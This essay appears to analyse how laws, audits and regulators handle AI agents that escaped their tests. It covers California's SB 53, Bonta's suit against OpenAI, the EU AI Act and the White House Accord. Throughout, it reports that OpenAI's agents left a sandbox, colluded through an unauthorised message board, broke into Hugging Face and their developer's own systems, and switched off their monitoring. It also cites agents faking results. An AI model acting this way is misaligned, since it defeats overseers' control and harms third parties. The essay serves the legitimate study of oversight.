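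An earlier draft of SB 53, from July 2025, came closer to this approach. It required developers to report the theft or unauthorised alteration of model weights if this could lead to safety risks. An amendment on 5 September limited the duty to cases of death or injury. The committee listed this among changes meant to answer the bill's opponents. Staff for the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told San Francisco Public Press that they could not say who had requested particular edits.

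The amendment undercut one of SB 53's main purposes, which is to make companies produce evidence that legislators can use later. This evidence is meant to address what *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and twelve co-authors, calls an "evidence dilemma", a problem much like Collingridge's. If companies have to report an incident only after someone is injured, the state will learn least about near misses, even though it could learn from them without anyone being hurt.

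Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted without a user's request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, after 165 companies and organisations had registered opposition. Wiener now says that rejecting it in favour of a narrower law was a mistake.

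SB 1047 would probably have covered the attack if OpenAI's unreleased model was large enough to qualify as a covered model. SB 53's compute threshold may have excluded that model.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, also tied reporting to risk. Developers had to report an incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", such as a model escaping or acting without a request. This wording would almost certainly have covered agents that left their sandboxes and broke into another company. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, so the original wording illustrates a risk trigger but is not a reliable guide to what New York now enforces. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws based on transparency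 and incident reports.

A risk trigger might have allowed some time to act. Suppose California had required developers to report any unauthorised internet access by a model in training or testing within the same 15 days. The OpenAI team that saw such access in late May would have had to report it by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack. The report might also have reached the managers who restarted the tests in July without understanding the problem.

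The result depends heavily on the wording, though. A duty to report "increased risk" requires someone at the company to recognise the increase, and OpenAI's security leaders did not do so on 5 July. Unauthorised internet access is much easier to identify. But a list of specific events can include only those its drafters think of, and few people in 2025 would have thought of agents building a message board in shared software.

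Developers might also complain about the number of reports. OpenAI told California's investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. San Francisco Public Press counted five companies large enough to face SB 53's strictest duties. If each reported 80 incidents, the state would receive 400 reports, which a small office could read. The number could be far higher if the definition included every attempt to cheat on a task, so a risk trigger needs a minimum level of seriousness.

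### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it became the first major AI developer to ask California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards throughout development.

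OpenAI proposed to define a serious incident as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" makes this a risk trigger. The definition fits the Hugging Face attack well, but perhaps too closely. It would apparently exclude agents taking over their own developer's systems, which OpenAI's agents did within a week of leaving Hugging Face. It is also unclear whether the definition would have covered the unauthorised messages and internet access in May, before the agents had attacked anyone else.

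Some critics suspected that OpenAI had a commercial motive. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who thought the changes might protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI says that its new safeguards have been expensive and have delayed its research. This objection, like David Sacks's objection to a lower compute threshold, is much weaker if small developers are exempt. SB 53's main duties already apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford to monitor their own tests.

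### Public nuisance

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, without waiting for an amendment. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists two legal grounds in its heading, public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law.

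Public nuisance is a centuries-old doctrine that English courts used against people who blocked highways or fouled the air. In California it covers substantial and unreasonable interference with the health, comfort or property of a whole community or a considerable number of people. The usual remedy is "abatement", an order to end the nuisance or pay for its removal. The doctrine can therefore address a continuing danger as well as past injuries. For example, a judge can order a company to fix a leaking chemical tank before everyone nearby falls ill.

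Bonta treats OpenAI's testing as a danger of this kind. He argues that the company knowingly developed hazardous models without enough safeguards or monitoring, ignored or missed signs of escape, and left everyone who uses an internet-connected computer to bear the risk. He dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". His position is close to that of Tucker and colleagues, who wanted to apply ordinary corporate liability.

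To show that the public was at risk, he has to look beyond Hugging Face, because a court may see a single break-in at one company as a private wrong. The complaint therefore describes other targets of OpenAI's agents, including code databases, public information websites, and foreign government databases that hold health information.

American courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. A California appeals court ruled in 2017 that three companies had to help pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was poisonous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to apply nuisance law to the sale of a legal product. Bonta has the advantage of suing in California. His case also concerns how a company ran its own tests, which is closer to a traditional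 nuisance than selling a product is.

OpenAI could argue that it has already changed its testing, and a judge might find little left to abate. The paint companies had no such argument, because lead paint stays on a wall until somebody removes it. Bonta would need to show that the new safeguards are inadequate or that OpenAI is likely to abandon them. The October report of agents disabling their monitoring should help him.

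Florida called ChatGPT a public nuisance in an earlier suit over harm to its users. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* describes this as an unusual legal approach that could set a precedent. California's case is less like a familiar consumer product case than Florida's, because the main model in the attack never had any customers.

### Unfair competition law

The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It protects consumers as well as competitors. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks some other law. To prove that a practice is "fraudulent", the state only has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived. It does not need to find a customer who relied on a false statement and lost money.

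Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it was breaking its own policies and missing escapes. He also contrasts the more than 80 incidents OpenAI acknowledged to his investigators with the 27 it had disclosed publicly. The difference is damaging, but how damaging depends on what each count includes and when OpenAI produced it.

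This is probably the easier part of his case. A judge can compare OpenAI's statements with its records without deciding how dangerous its models are. OpenAI could argue that its statements were too general to mislead anyone or that it believed them at the time. SB 53 also forbids false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those a company made reasonably and in good faith.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, pay back money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation. The total depends almost entirely on what the court counts as a violation:

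- 80 incidents: 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000
- 1 million misled users: 1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion

The second number is invented, but California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people deceived. The penalty would hardly matter to OpenAI if violations were counted by incident, but it could be enormous if they were counted by user. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million.

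OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards, and promised that the company would keep working with the attorney general on industry standards.

The complaint that OpenAI is being singled out has some merit. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, and METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents defied users, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These incidents are a good argument for industry-wide rules, but they do little to answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

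### The federal investigation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is using a similar general law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the commission had begun a consumer protection investigation that summer and had asked both companies for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month.

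The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits elsewhere do not outweigh. The phrase "likely to cause" lets the commission act on a risk of injury, which most of SB 53's definition does not cover.

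The injury has to fall on consumers. A customer whose dataset the agents copied might qualify, but the larger fear is harm to people who have never dealt with OpenAI. The commission might therefore find it easier to pursue misleading promises about safety, as Bonta is doing. It usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this general ban, but it can obtain an order that lasts for years and fine the company for breaking it.

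State attorneys general have also jointly demanded information about the attack from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, which announced the demand, described the experimental model as one that OpenAI had "released", although the company had kept it for internal use. The mistake is easy to make because consumer protection usually begins with something a company has put on the market.

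### What a lawsuit can still change

Bonta sued four months after the attack ended, by which time Hugging Face had closed the flaws that let the agents in and OpenAI had rebuilt much of its testing. Both laws he used were in force when OpenAI restarted its tests on 8 July, but the threat of liability did not stop the restart. Liability deters people who know they are taking a risk, and the managers who restarted the tests did not understand what the agents had already done.

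The delay was tolerable because the damage was limited and mostly reversible. If an attack shut down hospitals or released a pathogen, a court could do little more than assign blame and order compensation that even a very rich company might be unable to pay. But general law costs developers almost nothing if no such attack happens, since they do not have to file reports or seek approval.

The lawsuit may be most useful as a source of information. California learned of the 80 incidents from its investigation, and SB 53 had not required a report on even the largest one. Bonta says OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. A court can order OpenAI to hand over more and make its staff testify, but a settlement could end the case before the public sees much of that evidence.

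Other companies may draw the wrong lesson from Bonta's complaint and disclose less about their own incidents. The complaint relies partly on facts that OpenAI chose to publish, and a more secretive company would have given him less evidence. A compulsory reporting rule would reduce this disadvantage of being open, because competitors would have to disclose the same kinds of incident.

If Bonta wins, the judge will have to decide what counts as adequate testing, and neither law provides a technical standard. The judge could start with OpenAI's own reforms. For example, OpenAI now expects staff to respond to its most severe alerts by pausing the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A court could make that a legal duty for OpenAI, but Anthropic and Meta could still run their tests as they chose.

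## European product safety law and general-purpose AI

California had to sue OpenAI under laws that contain no technical standard for testing AI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the models' dangers and to report serious incidents. But the EU based the Act on its product safety law, under which duties usually begin when a manufacturer puts a product on the market, and OpenAI was still testing the models that attacked Hugging Face.

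### The product safety method

Since 1985 the EU has regulated many goods, from toys to machinery, by setting broad requirements in law, for example that a toy must not choke a child. A manufacturer must meet these requirements by the time it "places the product on the market", which means supplying it in the EU for the first time. Until then, it can build and test prototypes in its workshop without meeting them.

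A product's intended purpose determines which risks its manufacturer must assess. Small glass eyes are a serious choking hazard on a teddy bear for toddlers, but much less of one on a figurine for adult collectors. The manufacturer must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a toddler chewing the bear.

Technical standards supply the details. Under the European toy standard, a tester puts small parts into a cylinder roughly the size of a young child's throat, and a part that fits entirely inside is too small for a toddler's toy. A manufacturer that follows the standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities assume the toy meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer that uses another method has to show that its toy meets those requirements. For many products, the manufacturer declares conformity itself. National authorities inspect goods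 already on sale and can order a recall.

This works well for toys because doctors have treated many choking children, so engineers know how big the small-parts test cylinder should be. It also helps that a prototype in a workshop can't harm children elsewhere.

### Why general-purpose models needed their own chapter

The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, followed the same principles, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. These principles suit an AI system with one definite use. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants has to check it for discrimination, because ranking applicants is its intended use. The Act classes such systems as "high-risk". European standards bodies fell behind in writing standards for them, and the EU has postponed many of the duties to December 2027.

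A general-purpose model has no single use on which to base a risk assessment. It can draft a letter, write a program and answer questions about chemistry, and its developer cannot list everything customers will do with it. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, legislators who were still negotiating the EU's AI Act added a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

The chapter's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect health, safety, rights or society in the EU, and could spread through the many products that use the model. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer therefore has to consider the harms its model could cause, which can include ones that have not yet occurred.

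| | Toy | AI system for ranking job applicants | General-purpose model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the risks to assess | Intended purpose and likely users | Intended purpose | What the model can do |
| When duties start | First supply in the EU | First supply or first use in the EU | First supply; lawyers disagree about earlier stages |
| Source of technical detail | Toy standards | AI standards, delayed | Code of Practice |
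| Main enforcer | National authorities | National authorities | The Commission's AI Office |

*How the EU's product safety method changes as it extends to AI, simplified.*

Developers of models with systemic risk have four main duties:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that arise during development
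- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against cyberattack

The reporting duty was unusual when it took effect. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted anything like it by July 2025.

The July 2026 attack fits two of the other duties awkwardly. The cybersecurity duty mainly concerns outsiders who might steal or tamper with a model, but in this attack OpenAI's own models got out. The evaluation duty encourages the kind of test during which the agents escaped. A developer that never measured its models' hacking ability would have avoided this accident, but it would have broken the law once it sold those models.

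### A code that names risks in advance

The Act does not specify in detail how to carry out these duties, and no official standard covers them yet. For now, developers can rely on a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have, get a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but not the full presumption of conformity that a standard would give.

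The code names four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. When the code appeared, criminals were already using AI in cyberattacks, while the case for loss of control rested on laboratory tests and theoretical arguments.

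The code also lists capabilities that could lead to these harms, such as automating AI research, and tendencies that could do so, such as deceiving people or colluding with other AI systems. About a year later, OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages on an unauthorised board. The drafters had something close to this in mind when they listed collusion, and they did not need to predict the message board itself.

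For each named risk, a signatory decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm might be. It then compares the estimate with its limit, leaving a margin for error. For example, a developer might accept an agent that sometimes evades monitoring if the agent has no internet access, but refuse to connect it to the internet. If the risk is too high, the signatory has to add safeguards and assess the risk again. It should go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

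The signatory also sends the AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market. Large developers already do much of this under their own safety frameworks, so if loss of control never happened, these measures would have added fairly little cost.

Companies still set their own limits under this process. This is a weakness because Stelling and colleagues found that companies were especially poor at defining how much risk they would accept. Even so, naming loss of control as a risk lets the AI Office ask a developer about it without first proving that it has happened.

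### Why the attack was reportable, and a similar one might not be

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that European law required OpenAI to report the attack but may not require reports of future incidents. Applying the legal tests in turn explains both conclusions.

The first test concerns harm. As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, the Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

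- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face recovered. But if the customer datasets that the agents reached included personal information, the intrusion may have breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right in the EU. A regulator might also call the break-in serious harm to property. Neither argument is certain, because the Act does not say how much harm is "serious", but that vagueness leaves more room for argument than California's fixed figures for casualties and damage did.

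The second test, causation, is easier to meet because an indirect link between the AI system and the harm is enough, and no one has to have intended the harm.

The Code of Practice provides a clearer basis for reporting. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models, including cyberattacks, within five days of becoming aware of them. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were behind the intrusion, so the deadline would be 25 July. Bastians and Herbosch note that OpenAI disclosed the attack to the AI Office.

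If the agents had left their sandbox and roamed the internet without breaking into anything, OpenAI would have lost control of them in the same way, but there would have been no harm and probably no breach to report. A developer that had not signed the code could dispute whether even a real break-in had to be reported, because only the Act's vaguer definition would apply to that developer.

August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes a small near miss from her work as an AI auditor. A university's chatbot was supposed to answer general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, but it had started opening students' personal records. It did nothing further with them. The engineers fixed the fault and made no official record, because no rule required one. August points out that even for a high-risk system, a near miss that caused no harm would not have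 to be reported.

This fits poorly with the purpose of reporting. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which covers the parallel duty for high-risk systems, says that reports should give authorities an early warning. Injury reports provide that warning for toys, because a few injured children reveal a fault in thousands of identical toys. They would be much less useful as an early warning of an AI failure that might harm an entire hospital system the first time it happens.

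An earlier incident has already raised the question of how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that OpenAI had filed no official report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv says the rules required a report, but acknowledges that the law is not entirely clear about the threshold. It also describes the incident as recently discovered, so a stricter duty might not have produced a warning in May, when OpenAI may not have noticed the escape.

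### Models still in testing

All of this assumes that the Act covers the model. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, points to OpenAI's statement that an "internal-only research model" played the broadest confirmed part in the attack. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before a developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research models that have not reached the market.

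Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, argues that these definitions, read together, leave a central gap in the law. In its view, the drafters had in mind a finished model that a company releases once, and not one that is still changing and that its developer may never release.

The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares for *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. The Code of Practice also expects signatories to manage risks before release.

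Pistillo helps reconcile these positions by separating two questions: which duties a developer has while developing a model the Act covers, and whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. If OpenAI sells a model, the Commission can reasonably ask how it controlled that model during training. If OpenAI abandons the model after a disastrous test, there may never be a sale to bring the duties into effect. Product law treats a scrapped toy prototype the same way, but an abandoned model, unlike a toy, may already have broken into another company's servers.

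The Commission's guidelines might close part of the gap, because they treat later versions that a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same run as a model it already sold, the duties may have applied to both. They would not extend in this way to a model from a new run, so two identical attacks could have different legal consequences depending on which run produced the model.

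The Commission might also make an appealing but probably weak argument that the test stopped being exempt when the agents reached the real internet, because the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on a system's intended use, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside the test environment.

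A separate exemption covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which treats controlled laboratory work with less than a tonne of a substance a year more leniently than product development. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study it, but not one that a company uses to improve its products.

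The analogy has limits, since the Large Hadron Collider does pure science on an enormous scale. It still suggests that calling something a "research model" is not enough. OpenAI would have to show that science was the model's only purpose, and its agents were not under controlled conditions. OpenAI's better defence is probably the general exemption for testing before release.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He calls the AI Act "product legislation" and sees a related problem in the EU's rules on compensation for defective products. Under those rules, manufacturers can argue that a product left their control against their will. Gori asks whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it did not want its model to escape, or whether regulators should examine what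 the company did to prevent it.

### Models used only inside the company

After testing a model, a company may use it internally without selling it. California's SB 53 expressly covers the risks of internal use, but it is unclear whether the European Act does.

Pistillo makes a good case that the EU AI Act often applies to AI that a company uses only internally. The Act covers an AI system when a company puts it into service, including for the company's "own use in the Union", but it covers a general-purpose model only when a developer places it on the market. Under Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the Act, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

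A frontier model needs software, tools and permissions to work as an agent, so in practice it is usually part of a system. On this reading, a coding agent could fall under the Act as soon as a developer's staff in the EU started using it, even if no customers did. The opposite reading would have the odd result that the Act could cover in-house systems that use narrow, fairly weak models but exempt those that use the most powerful ones.

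Several obstacles remain. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. Recital 97 also exempts models used for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights. A developer could claim that its research agents meet both conditions, though the first would be hard to defend if the agents were building its next product. An American company might also keep the system away from its European staff to avoid the law, but Pistillo notes that this may not be enough if those staff use the system's output.

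Two cases at OpenAI show how the gaps combine. The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused harm, but the testing exemption may protect OpenAI. OpenAI later found that other agents could switch off their monitoring. Those agents were working inside the company, so the Act is more likely to cover them, but they may not have caused the kind of harm that makes an incident reportable.

### The Commission's first investigations

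Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents and access to models, run its own evaluations and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled from the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's annual worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, far more than under SB 53.

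Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the enforcement powers took effect, which is a small staff for this job.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release.

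In October the Office sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Constantin (2026) explains in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, which the Office had judged insufficient. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how each company had changed its practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

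By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings against both companies could begin that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This approach is shrewder than arguing about each escaped model, because both companies sell other models and must run an adequate risk process for those. A badly contained test could be evidence that the process does not work. But this approach is also the most vulnerable to the testing exemption, and legal experts have already questioned whether the Act covers internal research.

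Even if the Commission wins a case, its remedies may not suit the problem. Recalling a model does nothing if no customer has it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model in question and moved to another. He suggests that regulators could restrict internet access until a developer fixes its safety problems. That would address the danger more directly than a recall, but the AI Office would first have to establish its authority over the test.

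### Who decides what counts

A Commission spokesperson, asked in September whether Europe needed new safeguards, said it already had "everything in place". This is partly right. Terms such as "systemic risk" and "serious harm" do not depend on a particular technology, so the AI Office could question companies about escaped agents within weeks of gaining its powers. A 1992 American law lacked this flexibility when MP3 players appeared, because it defined digital recordings too narrowly.

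Broad terms have a drawback, though, because a developer is usually the first to interpret them. It decides how much risk to accept, whether a model is for research and whether an incident is serious enough to report. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

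Companies also have reason to interpret the terms narrowly, since a report may lead to an investigation. To ease this concern, the Commission's reporting form states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This helps, but it does not rule out a fine based on the facts in a report.

Breadth is therefore most useful to a regulator that already knows something has gone wrong. The Commission could ask about the Hugging Face attack because both companies had disclosed it. Asking about an escape would be much harder if only the developer knew about it and had decided it was not serious.

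More precise reporting rules would help with that problem, and the Commission could write some of them without changing the Act. For example, guidance could require companies to report unauthorised internet access, as California might have done, though a court might reject that requirement if nobody had been harmed. August would go further and require independent audits of test environments as well as released products. An auditor who visited OpenAI in June might have found the agents' messages, but only by examining systems that the company was not properly monitoring.

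## Financial audit, internal control and insurance

August wants AI companies to undergo outside audits, which have been routine in finance for more than a century. Auditors, managers and insurers developed their methods from long records of fraud, error and loss. In autumn 2026 six AI companies promised the White House they would adopt outside audits and stronger internal controls, although nobody had settled what an AI auditor should check. Some researchers would also require AI developers to buy insurance, which depends even more on knowing about past losses.

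### Audit and internal control after Enron

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and investors have to decide whether to believe the accounts. An auditor is an independent accountant who checks the accounts against a published standard. The auditor tests a sample of transactions, asks the bank to confirm balances, counts some of the stock, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair "in all material respects". An error is material if it could change an investor's decision. A favourable opinion does not mean that the company is well run or will survive.

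Internal control is a company's own system for preventing mistakes and theft. Managers separate duties, so that the employee who approves a payment is not the one who records it. They limit authority, for example by letting a branch manager approve loans only up to a certain size. They also keep logs that the people being watched cannot alter. Barings, a British bank, collapsed in 1995 because Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, also ran the office that recorded his trades. He used an account meant for correcting errors to hide losses of more than £800 million.

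The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships outside its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron. A larger fraud at the telephone company WorldCom came to light in June 2002, and the next month Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which made American law much stricter.

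The Act requires managers to assess their internal controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor must give a separate opinion on them. Auditors may no longer sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. Independent directors now hire the auditor. A new board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms, which previously reviewed one another.

These reforms cost far more than expected. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) predicted that companies would spend an average of $91,000 a year on the internal control rules, but a survey of mostly large companies put the first year's average above $4 million. Auditors still make mistakes. PCAOB inspectors found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the overall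 rate is probably lower.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers of checks, which closely resemble those in finance:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems
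- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

This design covers training as well as products on sale, so it reaches parts of a company that many other AI rules miss. An audit can also begin on a fixed date, without waiting for someone to be hurt. California's reporting law and the European AI Act were both hard to apply to the Hugging Face attack because it caused limited harm and began in a test, but neither fact would have prevented an audit.

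But the Accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The signatories accept that turning the commitments into law may make sense later. Until then, the best means of enforcement may be the law on deceptive business practices, if a company falsely advertises its compliance.

The September text gave no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to some deadlines in December. By 31 December, they will form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

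The auditors will therefore start work a month before the standards are due, and the companies will write those standards themselves. The December statement also makes the auditor's job less clear. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said the internal team and the auditor would both "monitor model safety", but an auditor who helps run the monitoring cannot independently judge whether it works.

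| | Audit of a large US public company | Audit under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Published accounting and auditing standards | The company's own minimum standards, due 31 January 2027 |
| Who may audit | Firms registered with the PCAOB | Not defined |
| Conflicts of interest | Ban on most consulting for the same client | Not defined |
| Who receives the findings | Directors and the public | A committee of independent directors |
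| Legal force | Required by law | Voluntary |

*Financial audit compared with the audits promised in the Accord, simplified.*

### Treating a model as an insider

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in October 2026 that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider who might err or be compromised, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. This is a sensible extension of internal control, because banks already separate duties without knowing whether any particular cashier is dishonest. It would also rule out letting agents switch off their own monitoring, which OpenAI did. The comparison is weaker on deterrence, because the threat of prison that helps deter cashiers from stealing does not apply to models.

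### What an auditor can certify without a standard

An auditor can check facts even without an agreed standard. An auditor who compared OpenAI's list of tests in progress with its list of monitored tests could have found the gap in monitoring that preceded the Hugging Face attack, without a theory of how models escape. Accountants already do this kind of work under the name "agreed-upon procedures", carrying out specified checks and reporting what they found without giving an overall opinion.

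An auditor can check whether a company follows its own policy, but this encourages companies to write policies that are easy to follow. An auditor cannot honestly certify that a company's controls are adequate until someone has decided what "adequate" means.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that two companies could both satisfy the Accord with audits of very different quality. Customers may not notice the difference. In her example, an evaluator agrees to examine only a few safeguards and issues a favourable report, which readers could take as approval of the whole system. The evaluator may also have helped design the safeguards, a conflict of interest like the one that compromised Arthur Andersen. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of conflicts, and reports that state what the auditor left out.

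Desai's firm sells audits, so she would benefit from rules that favour established firms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), whose author is a commercial auditor and would benefit too, argues that a credible market stops careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong. A company has little reason to pay for a thorough audit if its customers cannot tell it from a superficial one.

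*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded "AI Assurance Levels", which would help readers tell these audits apart. It also examines alternatives to having the audited company pay the auditor. Non-profit evaluators avoid some commercial conflicts of interest, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI.

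An industry body might supply the missing standards. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks among leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. However, the law requires most brokers to join a body of this kind, and the SEC supervises it. Without compulsory membership and government supervision, an AI version would have much less power over a company that disliked its findings.

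### Access, independence and models that notice

Dario Amodei wants outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* collects several objections to this plan. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks giving an auditor a million documents would be as useless as giving them none. He argues that auditors mainly need to talk to staff, but that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with staff may find it hard to criticise them.

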